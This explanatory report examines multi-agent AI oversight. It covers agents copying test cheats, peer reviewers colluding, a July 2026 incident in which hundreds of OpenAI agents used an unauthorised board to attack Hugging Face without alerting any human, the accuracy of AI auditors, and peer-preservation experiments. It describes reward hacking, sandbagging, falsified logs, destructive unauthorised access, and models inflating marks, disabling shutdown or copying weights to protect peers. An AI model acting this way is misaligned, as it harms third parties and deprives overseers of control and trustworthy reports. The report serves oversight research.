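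Claude models do sometimes copy. Hu and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking. When they showed models code from the trained cheater whose method spread most easily, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat between 52% and 85% of the time, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 copied it less than 1% of the time. Claude Opus 5, a later model, copied it in about 15% to 17% of cases.

The two studies tested different versions and used different tasks and kinds of cheat. Hu and colleagues also warn that a model may fail to copy a cheat because it cannot make it work. Lack of ability can hardly explain the result for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test and said so. GPT-5.5 looked less reliable when it could try again after a failed first attempt. It then cheated in about 15% to 25% of cases after seeing code from the same trained cheater.

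A company could therefore plant an example of cheating in its own log and see what each model does, since it would learn little from a general ranking of models. Including in every team at least one model that reliably reports problems also looks worthwhile, because one or two warnings had such a large effect. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise recommends monitors from a different model family, because when one copy of a model goes wrong in a particular situation, other copies are likely to go wrong in the same way.

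Vaid notes several limits to the findings. Most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, so they do not show how often a first cheat arises in ordinary use. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and other kinds of misconduct may spread differently. The experiments included only one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

### Habits that outlast their cause

Agents also keep private records of what they have done, and these can preserve bad habits. In the faulty-test experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again when they moved on to a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. The habit mostly disappeared when a new agent continued the work with only its predecessor's notes. In that case, 39% cheated, compared with 32%.

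*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found similar persistence in pairs of agents that checked each other's work. A rule allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the log was always too long to send, so agents that obeyed had to reject everything. Because approving sound work earned a reward, many pairs began approving each other's work from a summary.

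After the habit had formed, Cahyono told the agents that the reward had stopped. For the three models tested, pairs still approved each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds. Wiping both agents' memories ended this completely. Replacing one agent was less effective. The newcomer followed the rule at first, but many pairs returned to the old habit while the reward continued. A ten-point penalty had no clear effect, perhaps because it only cancelled the ten points an agent usually gained by approving.

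The most effective remedy was making the rule possible to follow. When the agents could send complete logs, the pairs that had been ignoring the rule wrongly approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. A company that finds many agents breaking the same rule should therefore check whether they can follow it before replacing them. Even with an honest alternative, agents may still break the rules. The agents with the faulty test were free to stop and explain, but most of those that saw an accepted cheat did not.

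### A fixed standard and a record that agents write

Agents change the log with every entry, but their actions don't change the rulebook. If the refund agent deletes a test, the invoice agent can still use the rule against deleting tests to judge the deletion. But once the refund agent has written "refunds fixed" in the log and an automatic check has approved the work, the log contains both evidence of misconduct and an example of how to get away with it.

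The two effects can be large at the same time. Suppose the company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks and, without a shared log, cheat on 7% of them. If five overseers each see a quarter of the work and detect 60% of the cheating they see, about 31 of the 70 cheats escape notice. Suppose instead that a shared log lets every overseer see everything, but cheating rises to 34% because every agent has seen a rejected cheat. Only three or four cheats escape notice, but there are now 340 to find and undo. This example is pessimistic and assumes that the overseers remain honest.

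When the workers are also the overseers, it is difficult to assume that they can read about misconduct without imitating it. The company could hide cheats from the workers by showing them only work that has passed hidden tests, but then the invoice agent would never see the deleted test and could not report it. It seems safer to give the full log to separate reviewers that do none of the work, and to let workers see the rulebook, the approved work and any warnings. The workers could still report what they come across in shared folders, but the company would no longer depend on that assumption.

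## The July 2026 incident in which no OpenAI agent alerted a human

In the faulty-test experiments, Vaid planted the agents that posted honest warnings. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and they could see what the others were doing. The attack is the best-documented case so far of how agents respond to each other's misconduct when no experimenter has planted one to warn about it.

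### From a stuck agent to an attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and intended each to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them instead shared an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 joined the attack.

The board began on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting, many of them probably stuck for the same reason. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

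The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the grading program would also check how they got the answers, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the grading. OpenAI's program did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

| Dates in July 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
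| 4–7 | Overloaded the internal server that held an earlier message board | OpenAI investigated, rebuilt the server and resumed the tests |
| 8–10 | Set up a new board and divided up the work | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11 | Broke into Hugging Face, with hundreds joining during the day | OpenAI did not notice |
| 12 | Many stopped running at the same moment, for unknown reasons | OpenAI did not notice |
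| 13 | A smaller number carried on | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 13–19 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19–21 | Lost their access as OpenAI shut down the tests | OpenAI saw an alert, made the connection and went public |

### Agents that knew and joined anyway

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for agents that had decided the attack was an intended part of the test, and found none. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

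Most of the premises of the argument for distributed oversight therefore held. The agents had all read instructions that told them how to do their tasks, they could see what the others were doing, and many recognised that the others were departing from the instructions. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although some may have done so only briefly. Only about a fifth of the agents on the board were involved at first, but the share rose quickly once one of them had shown that a break-in was possible.

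That leaves at most about 220 attackers among the other 670 or so agents that used the board. Many of those agents may have finished before the attack started or arrived as it was fading, so they weren't necessarily better behaved.

Wijk and colleagues also had an AI system classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grading, 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. They had no time to check these labels carefully, but the pattern suggests that most agents joined because they expected to gain something, not simply because they were told to.

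Some agents put the group first by volunteering for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, and others pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. One argued that a volunteer's sacrifice would save hundreds of others. The agents evidently could act against their own interests out of a sense of obligation, but that obligation was to one another.

### The agents that objected

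Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. OpenAI says "some agents" walked away and quotes two of them. Neither account gives a total, but more than 90% of the 533 agents joined, so at most 53 can have refused. An agent that refuses stays out of the attack, but the supervisor learns nothing from its absence.

Another agent had the power to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and held back because of the ethical risk, but it kept using access it should not have had. According to OpenAI, a few agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data, yet they told no human about the misconduct.

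In the clearest case of one agent overseeing another, an agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, using an account it had no right to use. It worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first one obeyed.

Peer oversight worked well here. The agent raised a doubt itself, a peer vetoed the plan on ethical grounds, and the plan stopped. But Wijk and colleagues think the agent that vetoed it probably took part in the attack itself. A group can police its members effectively by the wrong rules, as these two agents did when they treated deceiving a stranger as wrong and breaking into a company as acceptable.

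Deferring to peers also worked in the other direction. Another agent paused after concluding that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but dropped its objection when a peer told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. On another occasion, an agent announced a risky plan, said it would proceed unless someone vetoed it, and allowed about 40 seconds for replies. Nobody answered, so it went ahead. The other agents had little chance to object, because silence counted as consent and they had little time to read the proposal.

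### Why none of them told a human

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human or thought about it. They found ten candidates, some of them false positives, and concluded that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human but none had done so.

The reasons come from an AI system's reading of those few transcripts:

- **It was not their job.** One agent noticed exposed login details, wondered whether to report them, and decided that this was not its task.
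- **They saw no way to do it.** One observed that there was no user to notify. Another decided to stop using some data but thought it could not report the matter externally. None looked for a way to report.
- **They took the problem to the board.** An agent that found a private security key in a log called for urgent containment, but addressed the call to the other agents.

The count of three to six is less certain than the finding that no agent alerted a human. The AI system that searched the transcripts made mistakes elsewhere and could easily have missed an agent that briefly considered telling someone. But a report that reached OpenAI's staff would have left traces outside the transcripts, and neither investigation mentions such a report.

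In the earlier formula, the agents on the board had a fairly high *s* (they could see the conduct) and *d* (they recognised it as wrong). But if *r*, the chance of reporting, is zero, the formula gives zero however many overseers there are. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a one in a thousand chance of alerting a human, the chance of at least one alert would have been about 70%.

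The agents do not seem to have conspired to stay silent. They worked hard to fool the grading program and often tried to get past automated security checks, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Drexler's argument that large plots are fragile depends on members having to keep a secret and some being tempted to reveal it. Here almost no agent seems to have thought of telling anyone, so hardly any would have been tempted to.

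### How independent the witnesses were

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Counting agents that can fail together as one witness leaves at most two witnesses among the 1,200. If the research model wasn't inclined to report, its copies would all have stayed silent for the same reason.

The model was also unusual. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company had trained it for persistence and collaboration with other agents, among other abilities, and never meant to release it. OpenAI believes its agents learned to use unauthorised channels partly because it had trained them to work together through authorised ones.

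The witnesses were not a random sample of the agents either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% used the board. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, which may explain why none is known to have reported it. The agents most likely to object were probably working honestly on their own tasks and never saw the messages.

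OpenAI had also left out many of the instructions and safeguards that it gives to agents used by customers. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software from ChatGPT, agents were sometimes more than 100 times less likely to attack other systems. That result isn't direct evidence of whether they would report an attack by somebody else, but it is a reason not to assume that customers' agents would behave like those in the original test.

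The incident is weak evidence against a network of separately trained, mostly aligned agents, because OpenAI had not built one. It is much stronger evidence against the simpler idea that a company can run many copies of a capable model and expect at least one to alert a human. Many of these copies understood that the attack was wrong but did not report it.

### Why checking agents one at a time can miss what a group does

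OpenAI tests its models before release, and most such tests examine one agent at a time. In its review of the incident, the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that many safety properties do not carry over from individual agents to groups. A group may lack a good property that all its members have, or develop a dangerous one that no member has.

The payment company could face a simple version of this. Suppose each of its twenty agents may refund up to $500 without approval. If all twenty refund $400 to the same customer, the company loses $8,000, and only a check on the total would find the problem because each agent stayed within its limit.

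Stopping a group is harder than stopping a single agent, for a similar reason. The Foundation cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can form a group that does not accept it. The July board suggests how this might happen. The agent that started the board was running short of its computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then directed hundreds of other agents. The project could continue even as each agent's run ended on schedule.

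Groups also turn rare behaviour into common behaviour. Suppose one agent in a thousand would start an unauthorised board. A developer that tests 100 agents separately has a 90% chance of seeing none do so. If it then launches 20,000 together, about twenty will start a board, and others that would never have started one may join. The harm in July depended mostly on how readily agents joined, which testing them separately does not measure.

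How much the agents influenced each other is uncertain. They cited each other's conduct as a reason to continue, and the Foundation mentions research by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. But agents that were already looking for ways to cheat may have used their peers' conduct as an excuse for what they would have done anyway. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to give the same stuck agents the same opportunities without a board.

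Developers do little multi-agent testing. Apart from some basic tests of group abilities for Claude Opus 5, the Foundation found only one multi-agent test in developers' published safety documents, a simulated business competition called Vending-Bench Arena. A test relevant to the July incident could place one agent among several misbehaving agents and record whether it joins them, leaves or alerts a human.

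### How people found out

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble in late May and again on 27 June, but neither warning led the company to stop the agents. The company responded more fully only after the agents' heavy use crashed a server on 4 July. Security staff then found signs of a serious intrusion and removed the access the agents had gained. But the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the board, and the agents had a new one about two days later.

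The next warning came from the victim, Hugging Face, which locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. The companies then realised, more than eleven days after the new board was created, that they were probably investigating the same incident.

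The crash and the victim's disclosure came after the agents had done damage. If an agent had reported the board on its first evening, OpenAI would have had more than two days to stop the tests before the break-in.

In a related case, OpenAI itself also kept quiet. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company confirmed its agents' earlier use of the wiki only after Reuters had written about it.

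### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also clarifying who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

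OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents stated their intentions openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitoring to recognise this kind of behaviour, and misconduct that nobody has studied yet is likely to be harder to detect.

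OpenAI is also changing how it trains agents. It plans to reward them for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which would address the situation that led most of the agents in the incident to the board. It also wants agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

Training agents to resist their peers also has risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave conflicting goals to agents working in a shared codebase. The agents tried to shut each other down and escalated to sabotage. An agent trained to ignore bad advice from its peers may also ignore a justified veto, like the one that stopped the email.

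### The missing reporting channel

OpenAI's published changes rely on monitors and staff to notice misconduct from outside, and do not include a way for agents to report one another. The few agents that hesitated gave reasons that suggest fairly simple remedies. An agent that thinks reporting is not its task needs instructions that make reporting part of every task. An agent that sees no user to notify needs a tool for messaging a named team. The instructions should also say that other agents cannot authorise anything, however many agree.

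The reporting channel should be separate from anything the agents share, so that other agents cannot answer a report before a person does. It should also be easy to recognise as official. Agents increasingly work through shared message boards that people have approved, some hosted by Hugging Face itself, so an agent may need to ask whether a particular board is allowed.

Such a channel could have worked even if it had influenced only a few agents. If it had prompted only the three to six agents that already considered alerting someone, and each had independently had a 50% chance of doing so, the probability of OpenAI receiving at least one report would have been 88% with three agents and 98% with six. It is unclear how early in the attack those reports would have arrived.

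A reporting channel would also produce false alarms. If 1% of 20,000 agents each sent one needless report, staff would have 200 to read. They could start with reports about places or actions that several agents flagged independently, since a board with 1,200 users should produce more than one complaint if agents are at all willing to complain.

Whether agents are willing to use the channel is the larger uncertainty. Vaid's agents were all free to stop and explain, yet most of the OpenAI agents that saw an accepted cheat copied it. A company would have to test whether its own agents use the channel, preferably while other agents urge them not to.

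Someone must also act on the reports. On 27 June, the on-call staff already knew that agents were using a message board and saw no need to stop the test, so they might well have made the same decision after an agent's report that week.

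## How well AI auditors find misconduct in agents' logs

None of the agents in the July incident reported the others, but they left detailed logs of what they did and why. People cannot keep up with such logs, so one leading AI agent now typically monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Such an auditor can see more than a fellow agent does and has no other job to finish. Several studies have measured how much misconduct these auditors find.

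### How people knew which logs contained misconduct

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested five models as auditors: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They read logs from MALT, a collection that METR (2025) assembled from agents' attempts at software and research tasks. Hall and Thompson gave the auditors instructions similar to METR's so that they could compare the results. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Different wording might have avoided this, but a company should check that its auditor will do the task before relying on it.

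MALT contains 10,919 logs from 21 models. METR labelled two main kinds of misconduct in different ways:

- **Reward hacking.** METR found 103 natural cases by looking for odd scores, searching for keywords and using some automated classification. A person then reviewed each one.
- **Sandbagging**, which means deliberately underperforming, for example to hide a dangerous skill. METR found no severe natural cases, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the reasoning.

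Reviewers also confirmed that 1,014 logs were innocent. METR left another 8,229 apparently innocent logs out of its tests because nobody had checked their labels, and it expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong.

Both methods probably make the auditors' task too easy. Cheating that produced neither an odd score nor telltale words is likely to be missing from the collection, so overlooking it doesn't lower an auditor's score. The models instructed to sandbag were often obvious, and one wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to be a weaker model.

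### How much the auditors caught

METR's auditors gave each log a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Lowering the score that triggers an alarm catches more misconduct but also flags more innocent logs. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation, and both studies report how much misconduct their auditors caught at that false alarm rate.

| Misconduct | Best auditors in METR's test | Best auditors in Hall and Thompson's test |
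| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | 87% | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging | 78% | About 80% |

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the newer study, gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. METR's best auditor was also GPT-5, so a better model cannot explain the rise from 87% to 98%, but differences in the sample or settings may. With so few natural cases, the margin of error is several percentage points.

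Some cheats were easy to recognise. Every auditor flagged a case in which OpenAI's o3 altered the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass, and explained this in its reasoning. But METR also found that auditors sometimes missed blatant cases. When one agent tampered with the clock that timed its program, the auditor, o4-mini, gave the log a score of 0 and wrote that nobody had interfered with the timing.

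When METR hid the agents' reasoning, auditors still found reward hacking about as well, but they were worse at finding sandbagging, where an agent deliberately performs poorly. Reward hacking is usually visible in the code, while sandbagging can look like an honest attempt.

Neither study shows whether auditors favour models from their own company, which Hall and Thompson are only beginning to investigate. When METR told auditors which model had produced a log, they detected sandbagging no better or worse. This is only weak evidence against favouritism, because a single Claude model produced all the instructed sandbagging.

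### False alarms when misconduct is rare

Of the 2,690 logs that people reviewed for MALT, 1,676 contained labelled behaviour. The share should be much smaller in ordinary use, so a larger proportion of flags would be false alarms. Suppose the payment company collects 10,000 logs, 1% of which contain misconduct, and its auditor flags 98% of the logs with misconduct and 5% of those without.

1. Misconduct occurs in 100 logs, and the auditor flags 98 of them.
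2. The other 9,900 logs are innocent, and the auditor flags 495 of them.
3. The supervisor receives 593 flagged logs, of which about one in six contains misconduct.

At ten minutes per log, the supervisor needs 99 hours to read them. If only 0.1% of logs contained misconduct, about one flag in fifty would be real. For half of the flags to be real when 1% of logs contain misconduct, the auditor's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%.

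OpenTools reports three false alarms for every two real catches in the study by Hall and Thompson. At a 5% false alarm rate, that ratio would require misconduct in roughly 3% of logs, so it is fairly optimistic for a company whose agents usually behave.

A more sensitive auditor doesn't solve this. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested many models as monitors and found that those that missed less misconduct tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates). Asking monitors to provide evidence sharply increased false alarms where the logs contained suspicious-looking text that was easy to quote. It helped little with flattery and biased reasoning, which are spread thinly through a conversation, and the monitors still missed many of these cases.

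Rewarding auditors for finding problems can also backfire. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained auditors that question other models instead of reading their logs. When the reward depended on how alarming the findings looked, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. A better method had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included models without problems in the training to keep false alarms low. With this method, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the larger Opus 4.6. Developers who train AI critics to look for problems should therefore also give them cases that have none.

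Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not yet suitable where a company must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. For an estimate, nobody has to work out which flags are real, because the company can subtract the false alarms it expects. If a share *p* of logs contains misconduct, the flagged share is F = dp + f(1 − p), so

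p = (F − f) / (d − f).

In the example, the auditor flags 5.93% of logs, and the formula correctly gives a misconduct rate of 1%. But the company has to know *f* precisely. If it assumes *f* is 5% when it is actually 4%, then about 2% of logs contain misconduct, twice the company's estimate. Measuring a 5% false alarm rate on a thousand innocent logs leaves a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the 1% misconduct rate the company is trying to measure. The method works better when misconduct is common. It also works better for checking whether misconduct is rising from month to month, because a constant error in *f* hardly affects the change.

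### Asking a second auditor to agree

The company could require two auditors to flag a log before sending it to the supervisor. If their errors are independent, both will flag about 96 of the 100 bad logs (0.98² × 100) and about 25 of the 9,900 innocent ones (0.05² × 9,900). Compared with using one auditor, the supervisor would miss about two more bad logs but receive about 470 fewer false alarms.

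The gain shrinks if the auditors find the same innocent logs suspicious. With a correlation of ρ between their verdicts on innocent logs, the chance that both wrongly flag one is

f² + ρf(1 − f).

The same formula with *d* in place of *f* gives the chance that both auditors flag a bad log. The table below uses the same ρ in both calculations.

| Correlation | Real cases flagged by both | Innocent logs flagged by both | Share of flags that are real | Reading time at ten minutes per log |
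| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 96 | 25 | 80% | 20 hours |
| 0.2 | 96 | 119 | 45% | 36 hours |
| 0.42 | 97 | 222 | 30% | 53 hours |
| 0.8 | 98 | 401 | 20% | 83 hours |
| 1 | 98 | 495 | 17% | 99 hours |

The third row uses the correlation that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found between leading AI judges from different developers. If that correlation applies here, a second auditor removes roughly half of the false alarms instead of 95% of them. The second auditor still seems worth paying for, since using it makes the company miss only about one more real case.

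Requiring two auditors to agree loses a larger share of detections when the misconduct is harder to detect. If each auditor catches 80% of sandbagging and they err independently, both catch only 64%. The company might therefore require two flags for suspected reward hacking but investigate suspected sandbagging after one.

### Misconduct that a log may not reveal

The 80% figure for sandbagging comes from models that were told to underperform and often wrote about doing so. Models trained to hide their underperformance are much harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. An opposing team could not reliably identify which ones did.

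UK AISI explains that neither automated tools nor people succeeded by reading the models' logs. The team that trained the models had taught them to imitate weaker ones very closely, so the logs contained no obvious hints. More auditors reading the same logs would not help. Methods that examine a model's internal activity were considerably more promising. METR suggests comparing a model's performance across many tasks, because a pattern might show up there even if each log looks innocent.

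An auditor might also underperform without disclosing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses evidence that Astra, one of the five auditors Hall and Thompson tested, did this on safety research tasks. Labelling logs is a different task, so the evidence does not show that Astra is a poor auditor, but it does mean that a company should keep testing its auditor with planted cases that are hard to tell from real ones.

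People can help an AI auditor find misconduct even when they read only a small part of the record. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on models that included three saboteurs. Working without human help, the AI auditor identified one of them. A human found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the AI had scored highest for concerning behaviour. The AI had evidently ranked the transcripts usefully but failed to draw the right conclusion from them.

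### AI analysts in the July investigation

The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a real case in which people relied on AI auditors. Wijk and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and these copies often directed further copies. During the investigation, OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. The computing cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, though some of that paid for analysing the message board.

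The analysts made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could, but the excerpts made little sense without a lot of context, so they often had to defer to the analysts.

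The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second analyst, based on the same model, review the case. It suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the agent had the approval of the others on the board.

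Because copies of the analysts' model had joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues also worried that reading about the agents' collusion might make the analysts more inclined to collude. They did not see any analyst lie, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Using another developer's model as the analyst would have removed this doubt, but OpenAI might not have wanted to show its records to a competitor's model.

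The agents had falsified records of actions in at least 96 of the transcripts. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the AI search missed several of them, including some by the agent that had founded the message board. An auditor that sees the whole log is well informed only if the agent could not alter it.

The AI analysts did much better on a task whose answers the investigators could check. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the analysts helped build a program to estimate the times. The investigators tested the program by hiding about 139,000 known times and comparing them with its estimates. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The test worked less well for stretches with few known times, where one estimate was nine hours off. Still, the investigators could measure these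 errors, whereas they had no comparable test for a summary of an agent's motives.

Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But they could not have done an investigation of this size in the time they had without AI. Companies often have to choose between having an unreliable AI read the logs and not having them read at all.

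### One well-informed auditor or many partly informed peers

Suppose one auditor reads every complete log, detects 80% of misconduct and wrongly flags 5% of innocent logs. Suppose also that each peer in a group sees a random quarter of the work, detects 60% of the misconduct it sees and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent work it sees. The group would need ten such peers to match the auditor's 80%, even if their errors were independent, and together they would wrongly flag about 12% of innocent logs, more than twice the auditor's rate.

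The auditor's advantage depends on being able to read every log. At $300 per log, reading 10,000 logs would cost $3 million, so a company can afford only a few audits this thorough. If the auditor reads a random 5% of the logs, it sees about five of the hundred bad ones and recognises four.

Random audits may still deter misconduct even if they rarely detect it. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use large penalties to make up for rare detection, as do the bonds that Tomašev and colleagues proposed. If the chance of detection is 4%, the penalty has to be more than 25 times the gain from misconduct. A person may be unable to pay that much, but a developer can set the penalties in an AI's training objective as high as it likes. Gans and Holden find that with large enough penalties, rare audits can deter every type of agent, provided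 that the evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents cannot learn in advance which logs the auditor will read.

If an agent can erase the evidence, a larger penalty does not help. In that case, Gans and Holden recommend making concealment harder or misconduct less rewarding, for example by giving an agent credit for stopping when it cannot do the task. They also find that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden, much as the agents in July tried to deceive the check they expected. Their theory assumes that an agent responds to penalties as its developer intended, which training does not guarantee.

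Peers can help the auditor choose what to read. Five of the partly informed peers would together flag about 56 of the hundred bad logs, along with about 603 innocent ones. If the auditor picks its 500 logs at random from those 659, it reads about 42 bad ones and recognises 34, assuming it does not share the peers' blind spots. If the peers report nothing, as in July, the auditor has to choose its 500 at random from all 10,000 logs, and it finds four. A misaligned peer could waste some of the auditor's effort by flagging innocent logs, so the company should reserve part of the auditor's reading for random checks.

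## Whether AI reviewers protect the AIs they review

Hall and Thompson's auditors labelled old logs, and the labels had no consequences for the agents that produced them. In a company, a bad review may lead someone to retrain an agent, replace it or switch it off. Some AI models review more leniently when a bad review has such consequences, even if nobody has asked them to.

### The peer-preservation experiments

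Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown if the models did them honestly. They call it *peer-preservation* when a model instead acts to protect the other AI. The models were OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

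Each model acted as an agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain. One task was to grade the financial results of another agent, the "peer". The peer was losing money, so it deserved the lowest grade, which meant shutdown. Another task was to mark twenty of the peer's answers, which were too poor to reach the pass mark. In other tasks, the model had access to the setting that controlled shutdowns, or helped to clear a server that held the peer's weights.

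The model had no instructions to protect the peer, and its only information about the peer was a record of their past dealings. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes the main version of this record, a memory file about 47 rounds of trust games. In these games, two players do well if they cooperate, but each can exploit the other. In the file, a cooperative peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1.

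All eight models protected the peer in some way. Between them, they inflated its marks, disabled the shutdown setting, copied its weights to another server, and reviewed it honestly only when they expected to be watched. Google's models had the highest rates, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown setting for a cooperative peer in 99.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. These rates are extremes for particular models and tasks. The models protected cooperative peers more strongly, but they also protected some that had treated them badly.

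Having a peer also made models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown setting in 31% of runs with a peer and 1% of runs without one.

Claude Haiku 4.5 acted more openly. It refused to do the tasks, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is a nuisance, but it is much less dangerous than an inflated mark, because the supervisor knows the review has not been done and can ask someone else.

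The researchers used a good control for inflated marks. They gave the model the same work to mark without mentioning any shutdown, and subtracted the rate of inflation in those runs from the rate under the shutdown policy. If a model inflated the mark in 35 of 50 runs with the policy and in 10 of 50 without it, the effect would be 50 percentage points. Ordinary marking mistakes should appear in both conditions and cancel out.

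The two highest rates, for disabling settings and copying weights, had no such control, because the researchers compared them only with zero. A model might copy any large file that looked valuable. But the file was the same whether or not the peer had been cooperative, so general caution about files cannot explain why models protected a peer more when they had a better relationship with it.

### Artificial scenarios and ambiguous instructions

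In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that models in earlier experiments had resisted their own shutdown largely because the prompts stressed how important the goal was. The resistance almost disappeared without that emphasis, which businesses rarely include in their prompts. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

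This partly answers the objection, but the prompts told models that they could not ask for clarification and did not need permission. A model that was unsure about deleting something valuable therefore could not ask anyone. Some instructions were also ambiguous. In one task, the company wanted files deleted to free up disk space but did not say whether it still needed the peer's weights, so copying them first might have been ordinary caution.

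The scenarios may also lead models to role-play, which the researchers list as a possible explanation. A model that finds a memory file about a single trusted colleague, and then learns that the colleague faces shutdown, may continue the story the way stories usually go.

The follow-up changes these features one at a time. In one version, the company says explicitly that it no longer needs the files. Others use the name of the model's real developer, replace the trust games with chats about weather and astronomy, or leave out the line about permission. The follow-up also tests whether models rescue a customer database as readily as a peer's weights when the company has said it needs neither. It concludes that models protect each other "in defiance of user instructions".

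The team also ran the server tasks 400 times in software that companies use for agents, and Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights. This setup was still not fully realistic, because the weight file consisted almost entirely of zeros. In 16 cases an agent inspected the file and discovered this, but the researchers saw no major change in behaviour.

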